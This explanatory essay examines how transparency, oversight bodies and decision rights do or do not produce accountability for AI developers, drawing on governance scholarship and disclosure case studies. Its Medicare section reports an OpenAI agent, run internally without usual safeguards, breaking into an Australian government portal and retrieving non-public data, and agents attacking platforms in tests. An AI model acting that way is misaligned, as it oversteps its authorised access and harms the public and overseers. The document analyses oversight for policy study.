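# When AI Transparency Leads to Control: The Decision Rights of Oversight and Disclosure Bodies

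## What accountability requires beyond information

Governments, AI companies and outside researchers have set up many arrangements for monitoring how companies develop AI and how AI systems behave in use. Some are disclosure regimes, which require a company to give information to the public or to a named body. Others create an oversight body, which is any person or institution tasked with monitoring an actor's conduct, such as a regulator, an auditor or a board. These arrangements differ in what the person or body monitoring may do about a bad finding. Some include a decision right, a recognised authority to make decisions that bind others, such as whether a company may release a model, but many do not.

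In a hypothetical case, an inspector at a public agency has the right to read a developer's safety tests. She reads that a model gave usable instructions for sabotaging a water plant in 12 of 40 attempts, when the developer's own limit was 2. She files a note on the result and tells her superior. Three days later, the developer releases the model. No law requires the developer to explain the result, nobody at the agency has to respond to her note, and neither she nor her superior had the power to postpone the release.

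The developer was transparent, at least towards the inspector. Transparency means that information about an actor's conduct is available to people outside it. A document on a public website is available even if nobody opens it. There was also oversight, because the inspector was assigned to watch the developer and did so. But there was no accountability. Accountability is a relationship in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question it and pass judgement. Under stricter definitions, the actor may also face consequences.

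Writers on AI differ over which of these meanings they use. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) found that some call a system accountable when all its features can be justified to everyone concerned, while others require only that engineers can trace how it performed. Some attach accountability to the people who build and deploy AI, and others attach it to the system itself, arguing that its operators can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. As a result, people in these debates often misunderstand each other. Scholars of government had the same problem earlier, and some developed narrower definitions.

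### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, so that researchers can establish whether a given official or agency is subject to it. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

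Account-giving usually has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did, with data on tasks, outcomes or procedures, and after a failure it often has to give reasons as well. In the debate that follows, the forum can question the actor and dispute whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement. A negative judgement may lead to fines, disciplinary measures, a call for a minister's resignation, a veto over the actor's decisions, or simply the discomfort of having to explain oneself on television.

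Bovens breaks the definition into seven conditions, and the inspector's case fails most of them. There is an actor and something like a forum, and the developer has to hand over its results. But it does not have to explain or justify them, and the inspector cannot question it. She can judge the results against a standard, the developer's own limit of 2 in 40, but her judgement has no consequences. Some overseers lack even a standard. Lechterman argues that accountability can verify compliance with settled principles but cannot determine what those principles should be.

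The seven conditions also exclude much of what companies do voluntarily. Bovens requires an account to a specific forum, from an actor that feels obliged to give it. A developer that posts a safety report addressed to no one in particular, and was free not to post it, has informed the public but has not given an account in this sense. But the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, so a company that invites an outside evaluator and commits to answering their questions may qualify.

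The forum also does not have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, and many audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Instead, parliament presses the minister, who presses the heads of the agency. Passing a finding to a body that can act on it is called referral. The outcome of the inspector's week might have been different if her superior had been able to refer the file to someone with power over the release date.

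In this sense, an actor is accountable for what it has already done. This fits AI a little awkwardly, because the decision outsiders most want to influence is often a release that has not happened yet. But the failed test is already past conduct by the time the inspector reads her file, and the consequences Bovens allows include a veto over the next step.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) later separated this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which means being open, fair and willing to answer for oneself. A developer with excellent intentions can have the virtue without the mechanism if it has no forum to answer to. Politicians usually mean the virtue. Bovens cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick, who found the word "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 proposed bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. Most of those bills rarely used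 the word again, let alone defined it.

### Answerability and enforcement

The political scientist Andreas Schedler had divided accountability differently in 1999, into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the obligation of officials to inform others about their decisions and to explain them. Enforcement is the capacity of the body that receives the account to punish improper conduct. The information and debate in Bovens's scheme fall under answerability, and the consequences roughly under enforcement.

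Schedler allows answerability and enforcement to occur separately. *Truth Commissions and the Accountability Relationships They Generate* (Fernandez Torne, 2015) sets out his examples. The truth commissions of Chile and South Africa, which inquired into abuses under earlier regimes, worked mainly through answerability, with public exposure as a soft form of punishment. Elections work mainly through enforcement, since voters punish past behaviour at the ballot box whatever explanations politicians have offered between elections. The same separation could occur in AI. A parliamentary committee might question a chief executive for a day but have no power to act afterwards, and a regulator might fine a developer without hearing its explanation.

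### From opaque information to hard accountability

Both schemes largely take the information for granted. *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (Fox, 2007) starts with the quality of that information and examines which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions. Fox calls transparency opaque when the information released is unreliable or does not reveal how an institution actually behaves, and clear when it gives outsiders reliable information about the institution's performance, responsibilities and spending. Soft accountability is answerability alone, while hard accountability adds the possibility of sanctions, as well as compensation and remedy for the people harmed.

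Fox's central claim is that publishing a fact does not automatically oblige anyone to explain it, nor does hearing an explanation automatically give anyone the power to punish. His example is American farm subsidies. The data were ostensibly public, but a watchdog group had to invest heavily before people could use them. The group's work had an impressive effect in the media, but government payments to large agribusiness corporations increased. This case shows that publicity does not automatically change conduct. How often it fails to do so is an empirical question that a single case cannot answer. In *Rethinking 'What Counts' As Accountability*, Fox (2023) returned to the saying that sunshine is the best disinfectant and looked for the missing links in the causal chain it assumes.

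Crossing the two distinctions gives a grid of four cells, filled here with invented examples.

| | Soft accountability (answers only) | Hard accountability (answers and possible sanctions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque transparency** | A developer's public report states that it "tested extensively". When a parliamentary committee asks for more, an executive repeats the sentence. | A regulator hears a developer's excuses for late safety paperwork and fines it. The paperwork records that tests took place and omits the results. |
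| **Clear transparency** | A developer publishes every failed test along with its methods. An executive has to explain the failures to a committee that has no further power. | A regulator obtains the full results, questions the developer about them and orders it to withdraw the model until it has fixed the fault. |

The inspector's case falls outside the grid. She had clear information, but the developer did not have to answer for it, so there was not even soft accountability. The late-paperwork cell is the most likely to mislead an observer, because it produces a penalty and a headline while nobody learns anything about the model.

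A grid like this also leaves out the audience. Fox (2022), in *Accountability Keywords*, stresses the need to ask who is transparent to whom, and who is accountable to whom and for what. When a regulator withdraws a model because of a confidential file, the regulator has clear information, but the public learns only that something happened. Accountability can also differ by audience. Lechterman cites the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

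### Whether consequences belong in the definition

The developer in the inspector example had no duty beyond disclosure, so that case is easy to judge. Suppose instead that the developer must appear before the agency, explain the twelve failures and take questions for as long as the agency likes, but still releases the model on Friday. Scholars disagree about whether this is accountability.

Bovens agrees with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strom that the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. A forum need not punish anyone, but without the possibility, he argues, an actor is only providing information in a non-committal way. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone and can still be very effective at securing redress, and partly because forums sometimes reward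 good conduct. But if discomfort in front of the cameras counts as a consequence, almost any public hearing meets the last of the seven conditions, and the definition covers much of what Bovens meant to exclude.

Schedler's position is less clear. Fox quotes him as saying that without some punishment for demonstrated abuses "there is no rule of law and no accountability", while Fernandez Torne reports that he considers either answerability or enforcement enough. Both cite the same page of his 1999 chapter. The two readings are compatible if accountability is, as Schedler suggests, a "radial" concept, with a full central case and looser cases that lack one or more of its elements. The truth commissions would then count as an incomplete form of accountability.

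There are decent arguments for defining accountability without consequences. Fox reports the view that having to answer is already a tangible consequence, so requiring enforcement as well sets the bar too high. Fernandez Torne makes a related point about recommendations that a government does not carry out. An attorney general who has to justify a decision not to prosecute has still answered to someone, unlike one who declines in silence. Another argument comes from medicine, where some efforts to reduce errors encourage staff to admit honest mistakes without punishment, because frank admission helps them learn and improves future performance. Penalties could create a similar problem in AI, since a developer that expects a fine for every failed test has a reason to run fewer tests.

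Mansbridge (2010), in *Against Accountability*, calls accountability under threat of sanction inefficient and normatively unsatisfying. She argues that citizens need to depend on it less in relatively uncorrupt regimes, and proposes that they instead select representatives who already share their aims. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI developers, because the public does not select the companies that train AI models, and a company's commercial interest in releasing a product can diverge from the public's interest in delay.

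Sanctions can also come without answers, which is the opposite problem. Fox points out that an accused person can decline to testify and still go to prison, so he doubts that answerability is as central as many suppose. Elders of Richard Nixon's own party made him resign the US presidency, but he avoided a trial and his successor pardoned him, which Fox calls partial accountability. Fox also suggests the term "accountability-washing" for punishments so light that they legitimise the offence. The term might fit a fine that a large developer could pay from a morning's revenue.

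Fox prefers to treat accountability as a matter of degree rather than apply an either-or test, which seems right for tracing what happens to a safety finding. The amended case stopped after the debate and before any consequence, and being able to locate that point matters more than whether the case counts as "accountability".

### Who is to blame for unused information

Some legal scholars of EU transparency, writing about the draft of the EU's AI Act, reject the conclusion that transparency is overrated. In their view, transparency is meant to make hidden conduct visible so that oversight is possible. If no forum then questions the information and acts on it, accountability has failed, and the remedy is to strengthen the forums. Ordinary citizens do not have to read the documents themselves, because journalists, lawyers and campaign groups can read them on the public's behalf and alert a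 parliament or a court.

This is correct in the inspector's case. No further test result would have delayed the release, because nobody who might have read it could act. The reply is weaker where the forum has both the will and the power to act but the documents do not reveal what the developer did. The same scholars make a version of that complaint, arguing that AI policy increasingly accepts explanations in place of access to the underlying material, which lets the party under scrutiny choose what anyone sees. Their defence therefore covers only clear transparency, not the opaque kind. It also offers little to a legislature that has passed a disclosure law and nothing else. The result is accurately called an "accountability failure", but the legislature was the body that could have created a forum.

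Institutions that oversee AI differ in how far they can act on what they find. Under the simplest disclosure regimes, companies publish information and no body has authority to act on it. Investigative and advisory bodies can inquire into a failure and recommend changes, but cannot order them. Some American states require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to disclose safety information, and make state officials responsible for enforcing that duty. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Some authorities have blocking power, which lets them prevent a model's release or delay it until they approve. Inside the companies, boards and trusts have formal authority over management, and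 outside assessors called embedded evaluators have access much like an employee's. At the smallest scale, human reviewers check individual decisions that an automated system has made or proposed.

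## The powers an oversight body can hold

A decision right rarely covers a whole decision. One person may propose a model's release, another may approve it, and someone else may check afterwards how it went. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decisions into four steps to study who holds which. Initiation is drawing up proposals for using resources, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly. The paper groups initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

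Fama and Jensen's "Separation of Ownership and Control" (1983) tries to explain why large companies survive even though their managers are spending other people's money. Part of the answer is that these companies, like large law partnerships and charities, separate control from management. At the top is some form of board that can hire, fire and pay senior managers and ratify important decisions. Fama and Jensen argue that a board is not an effective means of control unless it limits the discretion of individual top managers.

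When a developer releases a model, members of the public are a little like shareholders, bearing some of the risk and making none of the decisions. But they have no board and no shares to sell. Fama and Jensen studied only private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, where investors pay less for a stake if nobody protects them from the managers. People who never contracted with a developer cannot apply that pressure, so they will probably have no control over a release unless a legislature creates it.

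Most bodies that oversee AI developers appear to hold only the power to monitor, and often only part of it. Monitoring, as Fama and Jensen define it, includes both measuring performance and handing out rewards, but the inspector who read the failed safety tests could only measure. The same is true of most embedded evaluators and investigative bodies. The Australian government plans to split the two parts between different bodies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Its AI Safety Institute would assess models, and a new regulator would penalise companies. Ratification is rarer and belongs mainly to company boards and to authorities with blocking power.

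An oversight body can control a developer without running it, and developers almost always keep initiation and implementation. Fama and Jensen expect organisations to leave these steps to the people who already have detailed knowledge, because that knowledge is hard to pass on.

### Seven powers in order of strength

Monitoring and ratification are broad categories, and two regulators that both "monitor" may have very different powers. The table lists seven narrower powers, ordered roughly by how much an oversight body can settle without anyone else's cooperation.

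| Power | What the body may do | Who must move next | If nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel information | Require documents, factual answers or access, with a penalty for refusal | The developer, then whoever has to read the material | The body learns nothing, or has a file that nobody opens |
| Demand an answer | Require the developer to explain and justify its conduct | The developer | The conduct continues without an explanation |
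| Recommend | Propose a change that binds no one | The developer or minister who receives the proposal | Nothing changes |
| Refer | Pass a finding to a body that can act on it | The receiving body | The file waits there and the conduct continues |
| Order | Give a binding instruction to change conduct, add a safeguard or withdraw a product | The developer, which must comply or appeal | The developer is in breach, but the product stays in use until someone enforces the order |
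| Block | Prevent an action in advance, or hold it up until the body approves | The developer if it needs approval, the body if it has to object | The release waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second |
| Sanction | Impose a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, loss of a licence or dismissal | The offender, which must accept the penalty or appeal | The penalty has no effect until someone enforces it |

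The ranking is debatable near the bottom of the table. Sanctions come last, as the strongest power, because they take something away from the offender. But only blocking is certain to come before the harm, so it is stronger when the harm is irreversible. A body with one power also does not necessarily have the weaker ones. For example, an agency may be able to fine a developer for late paperwork but have no authority to make it explain a test result.

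Information power, in the first row, also depends on the power in the last row, because companies can ignore a demand for documents if nobody can punish them for refusing. Under the Australian plan, the regulator could penalise companies that do not allow independent checks of their models.

Orders and sanctions are separate powers, though they are easy to confuse because regulators often announce both on the same day. A sanction such as a fine does not by itself take a faulty model offline, while an order to withdraw the model stops the fault but lets the developer keep whatever it earned in the meantime.

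### Defaults and the burden of proof

Two agencies with the same power to block releases can get opposite results. Suppose that each learns of 30 planned model releases a year and has enough staff to examine 12. At the first agency, a release goes ahead unless officials object within 14 days. At the second, it waits until they approve it. Without making a decision about the other 18 models, the first agency lets them out and the second holds them up, though most are perhaps harmless.

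Requiring approval is the safer default, but it has drawbacks besides delay. Officials with a long queue and impatient applicants may start approving files they have not read, and the public then gets officially approved models that the officials have not examined. How well a default works therefore depends on the oversight body's staffing.

The burden of proof also matters, because it decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. In the inspector's case the developer's limit was 2 failures in 40 tests, or 5 per cent. Suppose the law makes 5 per cent the maximum true failure rate, and a new model fails 3 of 40 tests, or 7.5 per cent. A model with a true rate of exactly 5 per cent would fail 3 or more of 40 tests about 32 per cent of the time, so an agency that had to prove a breach would probably lose.

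If the developer instead has to prove that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, 3 failures in 40 tests would not prove it. Even 40 tests without a failure would fall short of the usual 95 per cent confidence, because a model that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of passing all 40. The developer would need 59 tests without a failure.

Legislators can also let the evidence determine who bears the burden of proof. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose this for disputes over whether organisations must disclose how their decision-making algorithms work. If error rates differ strongly between social groups, or the errors fall mostly in one direction, the law would presume that the organisation should disclose more unless it can rebut the presumption. They argue that regulators should not accept claims of trade secrecy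 at face value, because the organisation may be hiding its own poor choices. Error rates are a convenient trigger because disclosing them reveals no trade secrets and does not help applicants game the system.

Cofone and Strandburg focus mainly on systems such as those that screen loan and job applicants, but their mechanism could be adapted to safety tests. If a system had 12 failures when the limit was 2, the developer would have to justify the release, instead of the agency having to justify a delay.

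### From a finding to a consequence

Even a body with every power in the table can act only on findings that reach it in usable form. Suppose a developer releases a model that exceeds a safety limit. An employee, outside tester or user first has to notice, and the finding has to reach the oversight body. The release must also breach a standard the body can apply, and the breach must fall within its remit. A data protection authority, for instance, may have no say over sabotage risks. Officials must then decide to act, though most have discretion not to, and their decision has to survive any appeal.

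The chance of a consequence is the product of the chances at each step:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each factor is a conditional probability. For example, p₂ is the chance that a finding reaches the body given that someone has noticed it, and p₅ is the chance that officials act given that all four earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the overall rates for each step would give the wrong answer because the steps are related. A dramatic failure is more likely than a subtle one both to reach the body and to make officials act.

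The following figures are invented. They trace 1,000 releases that exceed the limit.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Cases left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.60 | 600 |
| The finding reaches the body | 0.70 | 420 |
| The conduct counts as a breach | 0.50 | 210 |
| The breach falls within the body's remit | 0.80 | 168 |
| Officials act | 0.40 | about 67 |
| The decision survives appeal | 0.75 | about 50 |

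Officials act on two in five of the cases where they could, and they win three in four appeals. None of these figures is alarming on its own, but together they mean that only about 5 per cent of the releases have any consequence for the developer.

A disclosure law mostly raises the first two factors. Even if both rose to 1, the chance of a consequence in this example would be only 12 per cent. Evidence from outside AI suggests that the later factors do not rise by themselves. GSDRC, a research centre on governance and development, found that open data leads to formal sanctions only where enforcement is already strong, and found no evidence that it strengthens weak enforcement. One of its examples is Zanesville, Ohio, where residents of a mainly African-American area had gone without proper access to clean water for over 50 years. A map made from the water company's open data showed that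 the connected houses closely matched the homes of white residents, and the plaintiffs won $10.9 million. The map was key evidence, but the plaintiffs also needed years of litigation and a court that could hear the claim and award the money.

### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh the expected gain from an offence against the expected punishment. In its simplest form, for a company that cares only about money and is neutral towards risk, a penalty deters if

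p × F > G

where F is the size of the penalty and G is what the company gains by not complying.

Suppose the fine is $10 million and the developer can earn an extra $2 million by ignoring the limit and releasing three weeks earlier. If p, the chance of a penalty, is about 0.05, the expected penalty is roughly $504,000, and the developer comes out about $1.5 million ahead on average. To deter the developer, a legislature would have to raise the fine to nearly $40 million or raise p above 20 per cent. Raising the fine avoids the expense of more inspectors, but statutes cap fines, and a larger fine can lower p because the company will spend more on its appeal.

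Perfecting a single step is not enough here either. If officials acted on every case they could, p would rise to 12.6 per cent, which is still too low, and perfecting any other step would help less. To raise p enough, officials would have to act every time, and either someone would have to notice every excessive release or every such release would have to count as a breach. A reformer with a limited budget should therefore start with the officials' decision to act, though with different numbers another step could be the weakest.

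The model omits reputation, which can hurt a company long before any appeal ends. It also leaves out people who comply because they think it right, including engineers who would refuse to ship an AI model they considered dangerous. A case from Uganda gives some idea of what publicity can do without a fine. GSDRC reports that almost 80 per cent of grants for primary school materials were not reaching their intended beneficiaries. After the government began publishing the transfers in newspapers and on school bulletin boards, that share fell to 20 per cent. But Paul Hubbard later attributed part of the improvement to other policies and reforms, so publicity alone may have achieved much less.

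The model is also too optimistic because its condition compares the penalty with the company's gain and leaves out the size of the harm. A company that has honestly misjudged a risk will release its AI system whatever the fine. If people then die, the fine does not bring them back, and no court can collect more than the company owns. An oversight body should therefore not rely on the expected penalty to prevent harm of this kind, and needs some power it can use before release.

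### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody in the government knew until September. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor.

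OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which its security team had recorded by 12 August during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company had begun reviewing its models' conduct after its agents attacked several platforms during tests in July, according to *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Bernardone, 2026). *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Williams, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee that the breach "might not have been discovered" by Australian officials if the company had not emailed.

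OpenAI waited another 29 days before it sent that email, at 2.42 am on 10 September. Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have informed those affected much sooner. The email went to a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email.

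The government had broad authority throughout these three months. Australia had criminal laws against unauthorised access to data, and a parliament that could hold inquiries and pass new laws. But officials could not use these powers because none of them knew about the event. In the model's terms, the first two steps had failed, so the later factors were irrelevant.

It is also doubtful that existing law would have worked even if officials had known in June. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom Bernardone interviewed, could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but he called AI agents "a poor fit" for the crime of unauthorised access. An agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had the required intent or knowledge, which Hattie thought very difficult when the agent does things its operator did not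 foresee. In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). In November, a journalist asked him whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious cyber activity, and that they did not suit this novel case. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider policy and regulatory implications early on. The review also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

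OpenAI did take on burdens that a calculation of fines would not include. It apologised publicly, and Kwon travelled from the United States to face the committee. The company also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents, and it has notified over 100 organisations worldwide. It may have acted out of concern for its reputation, fear of prosecution or a sincere wish to find the fault, but the public record does not show which.

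The reforms Australian ministers announced in November address several of the steps. Independent checks of models could help reveal dangerous behaviour earlier, and penalties for companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents should help findings reach the government. A dedicated regulator would have a clear remit. Ministers also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reforms, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct. Prosecutors would then have to show that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, which is probably easier than proving what it intended.

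Mandatory reporting would have helped less in this case than the headlines about the September email suggest, because a company can report only what it has noticed. If OpenAI had told the right officials on 12 August, they would have learned of the breach 29 days earlier than Services Australia did, but still 54 days after it happened. To shorten those 54 days, someone would have had to watch the agent while it ran.

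## Public disclosure when no body has power to act

Some disclosure laws require companies to publish information but give no official the power to act on it. Legislators who pass such laws rely on customers, investors or voters to put pressure on companies. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen policies that require organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose, such as safer cars or cleaner drinking water. They started out as sceptics but became pragmatists after finding both costly failures and clear successes.

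### The disclosure cycle

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) breaks down how disclosure changes company behavior into six steps. A government sets up a disclosure rule, and the rule produces new information. Users take in the information, then act on it. The disclosing companies notice what users do, then respond. If any step fails, a company has no reason to change.

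For public disclosure to work, users have to want the information, come across it when they are choosing, and understand it. A restaurant's hygiene grade is little use in a town with one restaurant. Labels on hazardous chemicals at work have had little impact, partly because few workers can easily change jobs or persuade a manager to use something else. The chemicals' safety sheets are also hard to read, and Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60 per cent of the contents.

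Companies can also fail to respond to what users do. They have to care about it, notice it and interpret it correctly. A cereal maker may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers want less sugar. A carmaker may understand its customers and still need three or four years to redesign the car.

A disclosure policy can complete the cycle without achieving its goal. Fung and colleagues would say that such a policy has effects but is not effective. For example, if shoppers use nutrition labels to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

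The cycle also depends on who bears the harm. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant because they themselves could fall ill. Someone choosing an AI model to draft emails has much less reason to care that it failed a sabotage test, since the victims would probably be other people. A developer could therefore publish that result prominently and lose few customers.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success of public disclosure is the letter grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County display in their windows. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, and a month after the broadcast it voted to make them display the results. From 16 January 1998 inspectors issued an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and a card showing only the score for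 anything lower.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential sales-tax data. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times and inspectors arrived at random, so the date a restaurant came under the new system had little to do with its hygiene. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the period, but roughly 10 of those 15 points came from changes in the scoring rules. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to the cards where display was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary.

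Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A-grade restaurants (nearly $15,000 a year on average) and by 0.7 per cent at B-grade restaurants, and fell by 1 per cent at C-grade ones. Diners were evidently reading the cards, which gave owners a financial reason to care about their grades.

Higher scores might have meant only that inspectors had become lenient once a bad grade could cost an owner money, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital admissions. They estimated that the cards had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the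 adoption debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20 per cent result and then extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record shows a severe salmonella outbreak in Southern California. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling before the first card went up. When Ho's team applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, they found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

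When Ho's team used those counties as the comparison group, the original model estimated a fall of about 24 per cent in Los Angeles. But the model assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed a single trend in the comparison counties, when one was falling and the other rising. Once the team allowed separate trends, the estimate became a rise of about 2 per cent, which was not statistically different from zero.

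In a reply also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the fall is insignificant when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California, but find it pronounced when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho's team had tested for such spillovers and found nothing significant.

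The findings on scores and revenue still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But the hospital figures were the main evidence that lenient grading did not explain the higher scores. Without those figures, it is unclear how much cleaner the kitchens became, or whether the cards were effective.

Los Angeles is also an imperfect case of disclosure without a deciding body. The county could close a restaurant after two consecutive scores below 60, or for a severe problem such as an infestation. Fear of closure probably explains little of the improvement, because the typical restaurant scored about 75 before the reforms and was in no danger, and this fear does not explain why owners began aiming for 90. The inspectors' other powers mattered more. They could enter any kitchen and score it on a common scale, and in most cities the owner eventually had to display the result. An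 AI developer that writes its own safety summary faces no comparable inspection, scoring or display requirement.

Leslie doubted that the lesson applied everywhere. He thought a report card for health insurers would work less well, because some patients want the cheapest plan and others want the best care, and because insurers might improve only what the card measured (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). AI models seem closer to insurance plans than to restaurant kitchens, because their users want very different things and a developer can train a model to do well on whatever test the public sees.

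### Toxic releases

The US Toxics Release Inventory comes closer to relying on publication alone. A 1986 law requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The agency can fine a factory for failing to report, but this law does not limit releases. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list still fell by almost half in little more than a decade.

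Investors seem to have noticed the figures. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that the companies reporting releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first data came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

The drop in reported releases has other possible explanations. Fung and colleagues accept that manufacturers reduced their releases overall, but note that some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, while others made only "paper" changes to their estimates or definitions. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have cut some emissions anyway. Because the reporting duty was national, researchers have no late adopters to use as a comparison, as they did with the Los Angeles cities.

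The timing is also ambiguous, because manufacturers promised drastic reductions nearly a year before the public saw any data. Managers may have been guessing how customers and neighbours would react, in which case the cycle worked through anticipation. Or they may have been trying to head off stricter laws, in which case Congress's power to act was part of the cause. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a wider comparison of environmental disclosure rules, favours the legal explanation. It finds that such rules often fail to change behaviour, and that those with legal mechanisms show more promise than those relying on persuasion or economic pressure.

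### Three objections to relying on publication

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure normally fails because most people do not read, understand or use disclosures, and every new notice competes with all the others for attention. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of federal home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending.

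Some defenders of disclosure say it respects people's autonomy, so a notice can succeed even if nobody acts on it. *Disclosure as Distribution* points out that, on this view, mandated disclosure has not failed. That may be right, but this defense does not help anyone who wants to change a company's conduct.

Whether disclosure succeeds depends on its aim. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success* separates static aims, roughly helping people choose among existing products, from dynamic ones, such as pressing sellers to improve what they offer. Dynamic disclosure can work even when few people read it. Most diners in Los Angeles could have ignored the hygiene grade cards in restaurants, and an owner might still have cleaned the kitchen to keep the customers who read them.

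Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and that even those who understand it may be unable to change it. A model's code may reveal little about how the model will behave once millions of people use it. Ananny and Crawford also warn that people may become more cynical if exposure leads to no change.

This is a strong objection to publishing code but a weaker one to publishing results. A reader can understand that a model failed 12 of 40 sabotage tests without knowing how it works. But Ananny and Crawford's point about power still applies, because knowing the result does not enable the reader to delay the release.

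Shkabatur (2012), in *Transparency With(out) Accountability*, made a related complaint about open government under Barack Obama. His administration told agencies to put "high-value" datasets online but let each agency choose which ones. Agencies released thousands of datasets while keeping control of the information that would have exposed their own decisions. The older procedure for public comment on proposed regulations requires agencies to explain themselves, but industry and professional groups dominate it because they can afford the expertise. Shkabatur proposes requiring agencies to publish how they reach decisions and how well they perform, and adding the enforcement she found missing.

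The best reply to her is cases where outsiders chose what to ask for. U4's *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, a review by an anti-corruption resource centre, describes one in Switzerland. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs had awarded more than 40 contracts to a company without public tender. Journalists requested the documents, the federal information commissioner granted access, and the manager of the official involved resigned. The review treats the resignation as a sanction that access to information was enough to bring about. The journalists needed a commissioner with the power to grant that access, because what the Secretariat chose to publish would not have been enough.

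### California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. Shen and colleagues use the law to illustrate three common mistakes in transparency policy.

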